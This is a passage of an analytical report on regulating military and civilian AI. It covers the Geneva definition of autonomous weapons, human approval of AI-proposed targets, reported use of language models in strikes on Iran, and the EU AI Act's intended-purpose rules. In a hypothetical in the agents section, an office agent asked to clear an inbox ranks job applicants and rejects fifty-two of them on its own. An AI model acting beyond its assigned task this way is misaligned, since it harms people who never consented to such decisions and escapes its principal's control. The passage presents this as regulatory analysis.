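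Whether this matters depends on the duty. A limit on how armies may use autonomous weapons would not affect the pilot's missions, and doesn't need to. Duties to test a weapon or review its legality before it enters service should still apply, since somebody could switch the mode on in seconds. The December draft also had a paragraph against making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully, and a capability test would have suited it well. The chair removed the later version of that paragraph on 3 September, according to that day's United Nations transcript, because some delegations rejected the treaty-like word "shall" and a softer word might have weakened existing law.

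It is unclear whether the text covers a drone that lacks the autonomous software but could receive it through an update. The phrase "is capable of" is in the present tense, which suggests that the text does not cover the drone until the update is installed. With the Ukrainian drones that carry TFL-1 modules, a pilot selects each target shortly before impact, so the text excludes them, at least for as long as the software leaves that choice to the pilot.

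### Old weapons and the price of a wide net

A test based on capability is hard to escape by relabelling a weapon, but it applies regardless of the weapon's age or reputation. The American armed forces have already deployed systems that automate every function in an engagement, according to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank. The Phalanx gun, which has protected warships from incoming missiles since 1980, can detect, track and fire without a sailor choosing the target. Its shells could kill the crew of an aircraft. It appears to meet every part of paragraph 25, though hardly anyone regards it as the reason for the Geneva talks.

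China wanted to avoid this kind of overreach. It argued that emerging technologies should not include weapons that have existed for a long time and that international law already regulates. It also asked the group to delete the sentence under which a weapon is not excluded just because its class of targets is set in advance, because that sentence might bring in ordinary missiles. The chair refused, since the sentence and the exclusion balanced each other. Deleting the sentence would have kept old missiles outside the text's scope, but the loitering munition could have escaped it too.

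If old types were exempt, a navy could keep a 1980 gun, replace its software, and claim that the result was still a 1980 weapon. A list of exempt models might work for a while, and sub-paragraph (c) leaves room for one. Italy's delegate suggested leaving such exclusions to later negotiations.

Overreach does limited damage here because the elements prohibit only some of the autonomous weapons they cover, mainly those that can't comply with the law of war. For the rest, 日本時事新聞 lists measures such as a responsible human chain of command, limits on the types of target and on the duration and area of an operation, and, where feasible, a way to stop the weapon. A navy could probably meet these for a Phalanx without much trouble. A wide definition is tolerable when the duties attached to it are light or vary with the danger, but it would be much less so if everything covered by paragraph 25 were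 banned.

Paragraph 25 tracks the danger much more closely than a limit on payload or range does, but officials can't check it by physical measurement. That is a more serious problem than the one the old weapons pose.

### Weapons that target people

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supports paragraph 25 but considers the rules built on it too weak. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", as well as those whose target profile represents people. The quoted wording follows the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. The proposal covers weapons "designed or used" in this way, whatever they are called, so a weapon designed for another purpose would still be prohibited if it were used this way.

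Its main argument is that lawful targets are harder to recognise among people than among objects. A tank is a military object by its nature and remains one, but a person may be a civilian, or a soldier who was fighting a minute ago and is now wounded or trying to surrender. Attacking any of these people is unlawful. The organisation finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could target people without a serious risk of breaking the law. It also fears that police forces would adopt such weapons and that armed groups and criminals would obtain them.

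For similar reasons, the working paper calls for states to limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, warships and radars. Its example is a bus that carries troops in the morning and returns to ordinary service by the afternoon, when a weapon with outdated instructions might still attack it.

Both requests would define a narrower category within paragraph 25 and ban it, which is a reasonable way to combine a wide definition with a severe rule. Sri Lanka and the Holy See also asked for an express ban on targeting people. The December draft had limited targets to military objects, but the elements contain neither that limit nor a ban on targeting people. Before the November conference, the Red Cross complained that the group had done little more than restate general principles of existing law.

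Defence is one argument against the Red Cross's wording. Guards at a base attacked by infantry at night might want guns that react faster than they can, and the wording would forbid these even behind a marked fence. Ukraine's delegate warned on 31 August that an instrument will be effective only if states are ready to accept it.

### Türkiye's reservations

Shortly before the group adopted its report, Türkiye stated for the record that it would join the consensus on the understanding that the elements were a technical reference and created no new legal obligations. It would read "must" in the text as a reminder of duties each state already had. Türkiye has not joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires legal reviews of new weapons, so it did not accept that duty through this text.

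Some of Türkiye's reservations directly concern what the text regulates. It described paragraph 25 as descriptive and open to change, which (c) supports. It did not accept that references to human control require constant, direct control at every stage, and it wanted weapons to be allowed to perform autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within limits a person had authorised beforehand. It also stated that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data.

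That last point is understandable from a country with a large drone industry, but it removes the most direct way of checking what a weapon can do. Most other governments would probably take the same view, in which case each state will decide for itself whether its weapons can select targets.

Austria was unhappy for the opposite reason. At the UN meeting to prepare for the review conference, its delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

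### The November 2026 mandate

The convention's review conference opened on 16 November with the elements in front of it and several incompatible plans for what to do next.

The United States wanted a non-binding document. It argued that states could revise one more easily than a treaty as technology changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It proposed five more years of work, with a first version by the end of 2029. Russia also opposed a treaty mandate and maintained that existing law covers these weapons.

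Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol over 25 days in 2027, with a draft by the end of that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of two years and a draft protocol in 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

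Supporters of a treaty were in the majority, but under the consensus rule they could not decide the matter. On 29 October, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly voted for a resolution that called on the convention's members to start negotiating an instrument. The five votes against came from the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea, and China was among nine states that abstained. During the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The members failed to agree even on the conference's agenda and rules of procedure.

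The members endorsed the September elements and gave the expert group two more years to turn them into a full document. The mandate does not include the word "negotiate" and leaves the legal form open. In 2028 the group is to recommend whether to adopt the document as a binding protocol. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

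The group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027. It must adopt its recommendation by consensus too, so any government that opposed a treaty in November can block one again in 2028.

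## Deciding where a weapon system ends: networks and targeting software

Paragraph 25 applies to a combination of weapons and components, so somebody has to decide which components belong to it. This is easy for a torpedo, because everything that finds and strikes the target is inside one casing. It is much harder when an army links its sensors, analysis software and weapons in a network, and even harder when a person approves the software's proposals.

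### A unit that changes with each attack

Suppose a coastal command has four sensors, three analysis programs and five missile launchers on one network, and lets the network attack enemy landing craft without human approval. In the first attack, a drone spots a craft, a program matches its outline to a library of known types, and a launcher on a truck fires. An hour later, fog blocks the drone's view. A radar station detects the next craft, a different program checks it, and a launcher on a ship fires. Every part used in the attack has changed, although nobody has bought or modified anything. Even if each attack uses only one of each part, the network can form sixty combinations.

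In an EJIL:Talk! analysis of such networks, Sari argues that if components belong to a weapon system whenever they are "operating together", the system is whatever combination forms, and it may be impossible to determine that combination in advance. He adds that, because paragraph 25 refers to capability, a literal reader might include components merely because they could contribute to an attack. This second argument is open to doubt, since the paragraph concerns what the combination can do, and a radar station can't engage anything by itself. But the radar could still be part of an autonomous weapon, which would bring it under the duties that apply to the whole weapon.

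The consequences are clearest in legal review. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Türkiye has not joined the protocol, which dates from 1977. Government lawyers are supposed to complete this review before the weapon enters service, but the coastal network's combinations form only during an attack. Sari points out that states might have to review equipment that is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare, just because it may feed into an attack by an autonomous weapon. He finds it unclear whether the delegates intended this.

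Reviewing each component and setting conditions on what it may connect to seems more practical for lawyers than reviewing every combination or the network as a whole. They might accept the radar as a source of warnings, for example, but not as the only basis for an attack. There are already sixty combinations to review, and the number would grow with every new sensor. A review of the whole network would tell lawyers little about its worst combination.

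National rules differ on what a weapons review covers. Sari (2026) finds in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* broad agreement that a weapon system is the weapon and the equipment directly necessary to operate it. But the handbook of the US Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard excludes launch and delivery platforms, while a Swiss ordinance extends reviews to platforms capable of deploying weapons.

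If the new phrase means the same as "functionally integrated", as the chair said in the debate on 31 August, the radar counts as part of the weapon system only if the weapon needs it. According to the United Nations transcript of the last day, he did not include this interpretation among the understandings on paragraph 25 that he read out before the group adopted the text. It is therefore weaker evidence of what the group agreed than his statement on capability.

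The old wording also had a weakness. In a network with four interchangeable sensors, the weapon doesn't need any particular one, so a government could argue that each sensor falls outside the system. At an earlier meeting, one delegate feared that the phrase "integrated combination" might exclude distributed systems whose parts work together without physical integration, and backed the Red Cross's alternative, "a system including one or more weapons" (United Nations transcript). The looser phrase rules out that argument but covers some things it shouldn't, which is probably worth it while the main consequence is a legal review.

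### When a person approves each target

Decision-support systems create the opposite problem. They propose or rank targets or actions, but at least one human decision comes before any use of force. Sari classes three systems as decision support because none of them directly produces a physical effect. Project Maven, an American programme, detects and classifies objects in video and satellite images for human analysts. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-references data to check, for instance, that a suspect telephone is at a particular address, and then alerts an analyst. Lattice, made by the American company Anduril, merges the feeds of many sensors into a single picture. Anduril, however, advertises Lattice as connecting thousands of sensors and "effectors", a military term that includes weapons, "at machine speed".

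Such software can fall outside the Geneva text in two ways. If a missile can't launch until an officer clicks "approve", her click is arguably an intervention by a person operating the system, so the main sentence doesn't apply. And if she approves a particular building at a particular time, her side can argue that people determined the specific target, so the exclusion in sub-paragraph (a) applies. Paragraph 25 doesn't specify whether she must see any evidence or how long she must look at it.

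Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets and 50 of them are mistakes. An officer who catches 40 of the mistakes allows 10 wrongful attacks, and one who catches five allows 45. An officer who approves everything allows all 50, as many as a fully autonomous weapon with the same software would carry out. The text covers the autonomous weapon but could leave out all three officers' systems, although the one whose officer approves everything is just as dangerous.

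A government could exploit this to evade regulation by adding an approval button to a weapon that doesn't need one. But human review seems more likely to weaken unintentionally. An army buys targeting software because it is fast, the number of proposed targets grows, and officers who have often seen the software be right stop checking closely. Researchers call this tendency to trust a machine's output automation bias.

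However, a quick approval can still be meaningful. In NATO's procedure for planned attacks, analysts first develop a candidate target, and others check whether the intelligence is accurate and up to date. Reviewers then formally assess whether the target is lawful, and planners rank it against others. Finally, a pilot or gunner confirms that what is in front of them is the approved target, and ten seconds may be enough for that. Targets that appear during a battle go through a shorter procedure, so more of the checking has to happen at the final approval.

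Sari finds that software now assists at every stage of this process, although no existing system automates all of it. In some cases people still have a real choice, while in others they may only be able to confirm what the software proposes. The danger is greatest when several stages depend on the same data. For example, an officer may think she is checking a proposal against independent evidence when another program has derived that evidence from the same telephone records.

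### Claude, Grok and the strikes on Iran

General language models have made these questions more urgent, because the same model can write a marketing email and help find a target. The best-known case is the American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, which began at the end of February 2026.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 February that US Central Command had used Claude, a model made by Anthropic, in the strikes. The newspaper said Claude was used for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", as quoted in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). According to Digital Today, the newspaper's sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said that other major commands around the world also used Claude.

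The Washington Post then reported that Claude was inside the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, and that American forces had struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) relayed that account. Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran* records that the Pentagon did not answer the Post's questions about Maven's role and that Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment.

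In March the government acknowledged that it was still using Claude in the war. In June it filed a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, in a lawsuit over the gas turbines at a data centre owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. Stanley said that Maven had enabled American forces to fire over 2,000 munitions at 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours, and that xAI's model, Grok, was already in use within Maven. The Express Tribune's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026), an AFP report, combines these two claims in its headline. In the quoted parts of his statement, Stanley does not say that Grok helped to choose those 2,000 targets. According to the same report, the Pentagon turned to xAI and other suppliers after it broke with Anthropic at the end of February, so Claude is more likely than Grok to have been used in the opening days. The government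 was also trying to persuade a court that the data centre mattered to national security, which is a reason to discount Stanley's praise for Grok's efficiency.

It is therefore well established that a general language model was part of the main American targeting platform during a war. According to public statements, Maven generates target suggestions, tracks logistics and summarises intelligence. It is less certain which of these jobs Claude did. "Target identification" could mean summarising reports that mention a building or putting the building on a target list, and only unnamed sources link Claude to that task. None of these accounts describes a language model launching a weapon without human approval.

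Anthropic asked the Pentagon to guarantee that it would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would cancel the company's contracts and declare it a "supply chain risk to national security" (The National (2026)). The company's limit on weapons covers nearly the same systems as the Geneva definition, so neither covers a model that proposes thousands of targets to people who approve them.

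Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew this line in June, when Bloomberg asked him about a missile strike that had killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school in Minab, Iran. He called the strike terrible and said he did not know what role Claude had played, but maintained that the military's use of Claude had not broken the company's policies because a human makes the final decision (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). His answer shows that a developer may be unable to find out what its model contributed to an attack, so a duty to supervise each military use would fall on a company that couldn't perform it. It does not show that software caused the strike.

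The published figures also give some idea of how approvals worked, but not enough to judge them. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, and 2,000 in 96 hours is one roughly every three minutes. A single officer approving them all could hardly have checked them seriously. Twenty teams working in parallel would each have had almost half an hour per target even on the first day, and planners had probably prepared many of the targets in advance. To judge whether the review was careful, an outsider would need to know how many people reviewed targets, how long they spent on each and how often they rejected one.

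Craig Jones, a lecturer at Newcastle University who has written a book on military lawyers, is still worried. He told Fortune (2026) that AI had vastly shortened the time between identifying a target and destroying it, and he told the Guardian that the machine's recommendations were in some ways faster than "the speed of thought". His comments are an expert's opinion about speed, and they don't show whether officers used the time saved to check more carefully or to attack more targets, though the number of targets suggests that they used at least some of it to attack more.

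Groups other than armies with lawyers and approval procedures also try to use AI for targeting. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an adversary linked to Iran had used Claude to try to target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026). A rule about weapon systems would have covered, at most, whatever missile or drone the adversary meant to use.

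### Widening the definition of a weapon

One remedy is to treat targeting software as part of the weapon system even when a person approves each attack. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative* (2025) offers some support by describing autonomous weapons as parts of larger systems in which people, decision-support software and several kinds of platform work together. An error in a target list can kill the same people whether a drone or an officer acts on it. This wider definition would also extend some useful duties to the software. The Geneva elements call for testing in realistic and variable conditions and for adequately predictable and reliable identification of targets, as the ICRC notes, but only for lethal autonomous weapon systems.

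The legal objection to treating targeting software as a weapon is that a weapon, in the ordinary sense, causes death, injury or damage, and a program that lists buildings doesn't. A 2021 paper by the chair of the Geneva talks stated that a weapon system cannot be characterised as autonomous if its autonomy is limited to functions other than selecting and engaging targets. The talks operate by consensus, so that position would be hard to reverse.

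Treating Maven as part of a weapon system would also create practical problems. The language model inside it would presumably count as part of the weapon system too, along with the logistics tools that share its data. When the Pentagon replaced Claude with another model, reviewers could learn little about the new model's mistakes from a legal review of Claude. They would have to start again with each replacement or approve the platform without knowing what was inside it.

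### Separate rules for decision support

A government could instead leave the definition of a weapon alone and write rules for software that proposes targets. The rules could address actual failures, for instance by requiring the software to show how old its evidence is or by limiting how many proposals one officer receives in an hour. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) observes that militaries already use AI in intelligence, surveillance, targeting and logistics. Rules for targeting software would therefore apply to far more of today's military AI than a rule on autonomous weapons.

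Decision-support systems are also hard to define. The Red Cross and the Geneva Academy describe them as "computerized tools that are designed to assist humans" with decisions at different levels of command, which would include a spreadsheet of fuel supplies. Limiting the rule to software "designed for targeting" would exclude the spreadsheet, but it might also exclude a general-purpose model that staff use for targeting. A better test would be whether staff use the software's output to nominate, check or rank targets, whatever its maker intended.

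There is also no obvious forum or law for such rules. The Geneva group's mandate concerns lethal autonomous weapon systems, and the EU AI Act, which covers some civilian decision-support software, excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. A single country could adopt rules for its own forces sooner, but it might fear that they would make its officers slower than an opponent's.

### Duties of human judgement for any use of force

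The third approach regulates the decision to attack, whatever equipment people used to reach it. Existing law does some of this. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari notes that this duty is also part of customary law, so it binds states that never joined the protocol, including the United States.

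He divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding what the target is in legal terms, and identifying the particular person or object to be attacked. An officer who sees only coordinates and a confidence score can do little of this herself. She can do more if she sees the images, their dates and the reasons for the proposal. The duty to verify is harder to escape than a definition of autonomous weapons, because adding an approver doesn't satisfy it unless somebody has actually verified the target.

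The word "feasible" weakens the duty to verify targets, because a commander who receives a thousand proposed targets in a day may claim that he could spend only a minute on each. Attacking fewer targets would leave more time for each, but commanders under fire will not always have that choice, and a court would hesitate to second-guess them. The duty also falls on the people who plan and order attacks, although the company that trained the model is better placed to fix a recurring error.

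The Geneva elements are more specific. Paragraph 36 lists practical measures for human judgement and control, which the ICRC urged states to keep in full. But the paragraph applies only to the weapons that paragraph 25 describes. Extending the measures to every attack would remove the advantage of a nominal approval. Britain's delegate argued for focusing on people, telling the group that the human exercises judgement and the system does not (United Nations transcript). But governments would probably resist a broader duty more firmly, given Türkiye's reservations about even the existing wording.

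A general phrase such as "meaningful human control" would achieve little by itself. The campaign group Article 36 argued that it is only shorthand until specific obligations give it substance, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. One such obligation could be to record who gave each approval, what evidence they saw and how long they took, along with the proposals they rejected. Few armies would show these records to a foreign inspector, but their own investigators could use them after a strike like the one in Minab, for example to identify an officer who had approved 400 proposals in a shift without rejecting any.

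## Regulating AI systems by intended purpose: the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates software that helps people make decisions mostly by what its maker says it is for, rather than by what its users do with it. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A company that sells a high-risk system must, among other things, manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works and make human oversight possible.

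### What counts as an AI system

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" (quoted in full in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026). The outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. They must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment, a condition that nearly any output meets. The system may adapt after release but doesn't have to.

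The word "infers" in the Act's definition of an AI system excludes most ordinary software. Suppose a personnel manager writes a spreadsheet formula that gives applicants two points for each year of recent experience and rejects anyone with fewer than ten. The formula follows a rule that a person wrote, so it is not an AI system. If a vendor instead trains a program on past hiring decisions, and the program works out its own weights, the definition covers it. Both could reject a good applicant who spent six years raising children, but the Act covers only the trained program. Equality law still applies to the formula.

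### Two routes to high-risk

The first route to high-risk status is through product safety law. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if two conditions hold. The system must be either a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws in the Act's Annex I, such as a lift or a medical device, or such a product itself. Those laws must also require a third party to assess the product.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, clarified what counts as a safety component. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that serves only convenience or efficiency does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

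Under the EU AI Act, the same code for detecting people in camera images can be high-risk in one use and not in another. It is a safety component when it stops lift doors from closing on a passenger, but it is not high-risk when it counts customers in a shop so that the manager knows when to open another till.

The second route is a list of uses in Annex III, grouped into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The list is exhaustive, although the Commission can add to it.

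Under the AI Act, the same software can be high-risk or not, depending on its intended purpose. The European Commission considers a tool high-risk if it compares CVs with a job description and ranks the applicants for an employer. A tool that makes much the same comparison to help an applicant improve her CV falls outside the Act's list of high-risk uses. Similarly, a border gate that checks a traveller's face against her passport photograph is not a remote identification system, but it becomes one if it also searches a criminal database.

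The Act therefore regulates a system together with its intended purpose. This works well for many risks. For example, a bad comparison of CVs does an applicant little harm when only she reads it, but she may lose a job when an employer reads it. The approach works much less well for dangerous knowledge that is present in every product built on a model, and the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

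### A chatbot and a pile of CVs

Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider is broadly whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under their own name.

The European Commission proposes to treat an AI system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, particularly when those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Suppose a company sells a general chatbot for writing, coding and answering questions, and says nothing about recruitment, which Annex III covers. Any good chatbot can compare CVs, so under the proposal the company would be selling a high-risk system.

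That is a bold reading of the Act. The company could reply that the Act defines purpose by what a provider specifies, and that not mentioning recruiters doesn't show an intention to serve them. The Commission published the draft for consultation in May 2026. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

In the second, simpler case, a recruitment firm licenses the chatbot, adds its own instructions and sells the result as a screening assistant that scores applicants from 0 to 100. Annex III covers this use, and the recruitment firm is the provider. This holds even if a human recruiter can overrule every score, because the European Commission maintains that human involvement has "no effect on the classification". Under the Geneva text, by contrast, an officer's click might take a weapon out of scope.

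In the third case, a hotel with thirty employees subscribes to the plain chatbot, and its manager pastes in 200 CVs and asks for the best ten. The chatbot company has clearly ruled out recruitment in all its materials. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The hotel would then have to document and assess a system it did not build, and the chatbot company would no longer count as the provider of that particular system.

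According to the amended text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, the original provider must normally help its successor by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing. But it has no such duty if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. If the chatbot company consistently excludes high-risk uses, it therefore keeps the chatbot out of the high-risk class and has no duty to help the hotel. Another paragraph of Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any model inside it, but a supplier that has forbidden the use would probably refuse to sign.

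| Case | High-risk? | Who has the provider's duties? |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot, recruitment clearly excluded | No | Nobody |
| General chatbot, presented as fit for anything | Yes, on the Commission's draft reading | The chatbot company |
| Screening assistant built on the chatbot | Yes | The recruitment firm |
| Hotel screens applicants, recruitment excluded | Yes | The hotel, if it has changed the purpose |
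| Hotel screens applicants, chatbot presented as fit for anything | Yes, on the draft reading | The chatbot company |

The hotel manager does the same thing in the last two rows, and the chatbot company's wording determines who is responsible. If it's the hotel, the duty falls on someone who can't retrain the model or inspect its training data. A reasonable defence of this result is that employers who face such duties will buy a proper screening tool instead, but this assumes they know about the duties. A manager who pastes CVs into a chat window probably doesn't, and no inspector would notice the practice.

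It is also unclear whether one afternoon's work counts as changing a system's intended purpose or only as misusing it. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

### Disclaimers in the terms of use

The European Commission considers that a chatbot company can't avoid the AI Act's high-risk rules just by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of use if its examples or marketing promote those uses. For example, a company can't prohibit use in recruitment in its terms and then advertise the chatbot for recruitment on its home page. The limits have to be clear, concrete and coherent across all its materials.

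A company fails the Commission's test if it disclaims a use that it promotes elsewhere. But a company whose materials all exclude recruitment appears to meet the test even if thousands of employers use its chatbot to screen applicants, because the test concerns what the company communicates and the draft does not require it to block the use.

EU legislators have already gone further for another harm. Since 2 December 2026, the amended Act has banned the sale of systems that make sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Parliament and Council's text applies the ban both to systems intended for that purpose and to any system that lacks reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly produces such images. A disclaimer alone is not enough to avoid the ban.

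A similar test for recruitment would make chatbot companies either block the ranking of applicants or accept the high-risk duties. But it would be harder to apply, because people have many good reasons to ask a chatbot about CVs and almost never have a good reason to make sexual images of a stranger without consent. The chatbot also can't easily tell an applicant from an employer.

### Claims that a tool only prepares a decision

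Article 6(3) offers a second way out. A provider can exempt a system that falls under Annex III if the system is meant to do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that somebody else will make.

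None of them applies if the system profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things such as their performance, reliability or behaviour. The screening assistant does this when it scores applicants.

The exceptions exist to prevent overreach, and the European Commission gives examples from recruitment. Software that schedules interviews or checks whether a lawyer belongs to the bar is exempt. So is software that writes a job description from a recruiter's requirements, but software that generates the requirements itself is not, because they can determine who gets the job.

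The difficult cases concern preparatory tasks. The Commission roughly distinguishes software that supplies general information from software that evaluates a particular case. Showing a benefits officer the relevant law counts as preparing her decision, but recommending an outcome for one claimant does not. Even sorting documents into "useful" and "less useful" falls outside the separate exemption for procedural tasks.

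This test is fairly strict but leaves some close calls. The draft exempts a system that organises CVs into a database for recruiters to search, but treats a tool that searches CV databases against a recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist as high-risk. A search function that puts the best matches first has features of both. If it returns 300 CVs and the recruiter reads only the first twenty, the other 280 candidates are rejected because of how the system ranked them.

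The provider makes the first judgement about whether its system is exempt. It must document its reasons before the system goes on sale and enter the system in an EU database, though the 2026 amendments shortened the entry. Authorities can ask for the full assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The database helps authorities find systems whose providers register them, but a provider that decides its tool was never within Annex III, rather than exempt from it, has nothing to enter.

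### Splitting a decision across tools

A vendor could also divide the screening assistant into three products. The first extracts skills from CVs, the second measures how closely a list of skills matches a job description, and the third fills the interview calendar, starting with the closest matches. Together they determine who gets an interview, although each sounds like clerical work.

The European Commission treats several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. An exemption for one part then no longer applies. Only functions that are genuinely separable and don't feed into the decision can stay outside that system.

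This works well against a single vendor, who knows how the parts fit together, but less well if three companies make the three tools and the employer connects them. Each company can truthfully describe its own product as harmless, and the employer may be the only one who has seen the combined system. Presumably the employer then becomes the provider, as the hotel did. The coastal defence network raised much the same problem, since its components formed a dangerous combination that none of their makers had sold.

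### Agents that choose their own tasks

Providers apply the intended purpose test before they sell a system. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal, and it may choose its tasks long after the sale.

Suppose a hotel manager gives an office agent access to her email and asks it to clear the backlog. The agent finds sixty applications for a receptionist's job, compares them, forwards eight to her and sends rejections to the other fifty-two applicants. The agent has plainly selected job applicants, but neither the provider, which sold an office assistant, nor the manager, who asked for help with her email, chose recruitment as a purpose.

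The European Commission mentions agents only briefly when discussing complex systems. It would assess an agent's linked actions as a whole, as it would the split tools, if they "serve in conjunction an intended high-risk purpose". A vendor therefore couldn't avoid the high-risk rules by dividing a recruitment agent's work into small steps, but the rules would still apply only if somebody had intended the agent to be used for recruitment.

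The Commission's broad reading of general-purpose systems could fill the gap. If the provider advertised the agent as able to handle any office work, its intended purpose would include the high-risk uses, and the provider would have the duties from the start. Taken literally, though, this reading would overreach. It would require the provider to prepare the agent for recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and every other listed use it had not excluded, although most customers would only want it to answer email.

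A provider would more likely exclude all those uses in its materials. The agent would then not be high-risk when the hotel buys it, and it would be hard to argue that the manager changed its purpose by asking it to tidy the inbox. The high-risk rules would not protect the fifty-two rejected applicants, even though nobody had set out to evade those rules.

Two fixes seem possible, though neither is in the Act's current high-risk rules. One is to require that an agent's exclusions work in practice, so that it stops and asks before it ranks applicants, much as the new ban on intimate images requires safeguards. The other is to attach some duties to the act of selecting people, regardless of the software used or what its maker intended. The second is harder to evade, but it applies later, and an official may learn of the selection only from a rejected applicant.

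### Military, defence and national security

Purpose also limits the Act's scope. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems to the extent that people sell or use them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies to any kind of organisation, including private contractors. The 2026 amendments did not change it.

The Act's military exemption applies only when a system is used exclusively for military purposes. Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, covers systems that move between military and other uses or serve both. If an organisation puts a military system to civilian, humanitarian or police use, even temporarily, the Act applies and the organisation must make sure the system complies. If a company sells one system for both military and civilian purposes, the company must make sure it complies. A civilian system falls outside the Act when an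 army uses it for military purposes.

Suppose an army has software that finds people in drone footage. It lends the software to a rescue service during a flood, and later to the police, who use it to match faces in recorded footage against a database of suspects. The Act covers both uses, but searching for stranded people probably triggers few duties. Matching the faces is remote biometric identification, which Annex III lists as high-risk, and the police would be responsible for software that an arms company built without the Act in mind. The company may also regard its documentation as secret.

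A government could try to avoid this by describing police surveillance as national security. The word "exclusively" makes that harder when the same officers also use the system to catch burglars. But national security is largely a matter for the member states, and outsiders will seldom be able to check the government's claim.

### When the duties start

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. Legislators originally set 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for those in regulated products. According to the Official Journal, where the European Parliament and Council published the amending regulation on 24 July 2026, the dates are now:

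- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of Annex III, including recruitment tools
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of the product laws in Annex I.

The official reasons for the delay include missing technical standards and national authorities that were not ready. The European Parliament's research service reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, which covers quality management.

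Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the amendments were "more cosmetic than real". This is about right for recruitment software, since the test is the same and only the date has changed. The change for machinery is more substantial, because legislators removed industrial machines from the Act's direct high-risk requirements. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery law by August 2028, so a factory robot is again regulated mainly as a machine.

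The rules apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. One lawfully sold unit is enough to extend this exemption to later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. A vendor therefore has good reason to release its screening assistant in November 2027. The exemption suits a product like a lift, whose design may stay the same for years, but the recruitment firm's assistant runs on a model that another company may replace every few months. The firm would have to work out whether each replacement significantly changes its own product's design.

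## Regulating models, and deciding when a changed model is a new one

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a law about products and their uses. ChatGPT then made it obvious that thousands of products could run on the same model, and by the time Parliament and the Council agreed on a text in December 2023, the legislators had added a chapter on general-purpose AI models.

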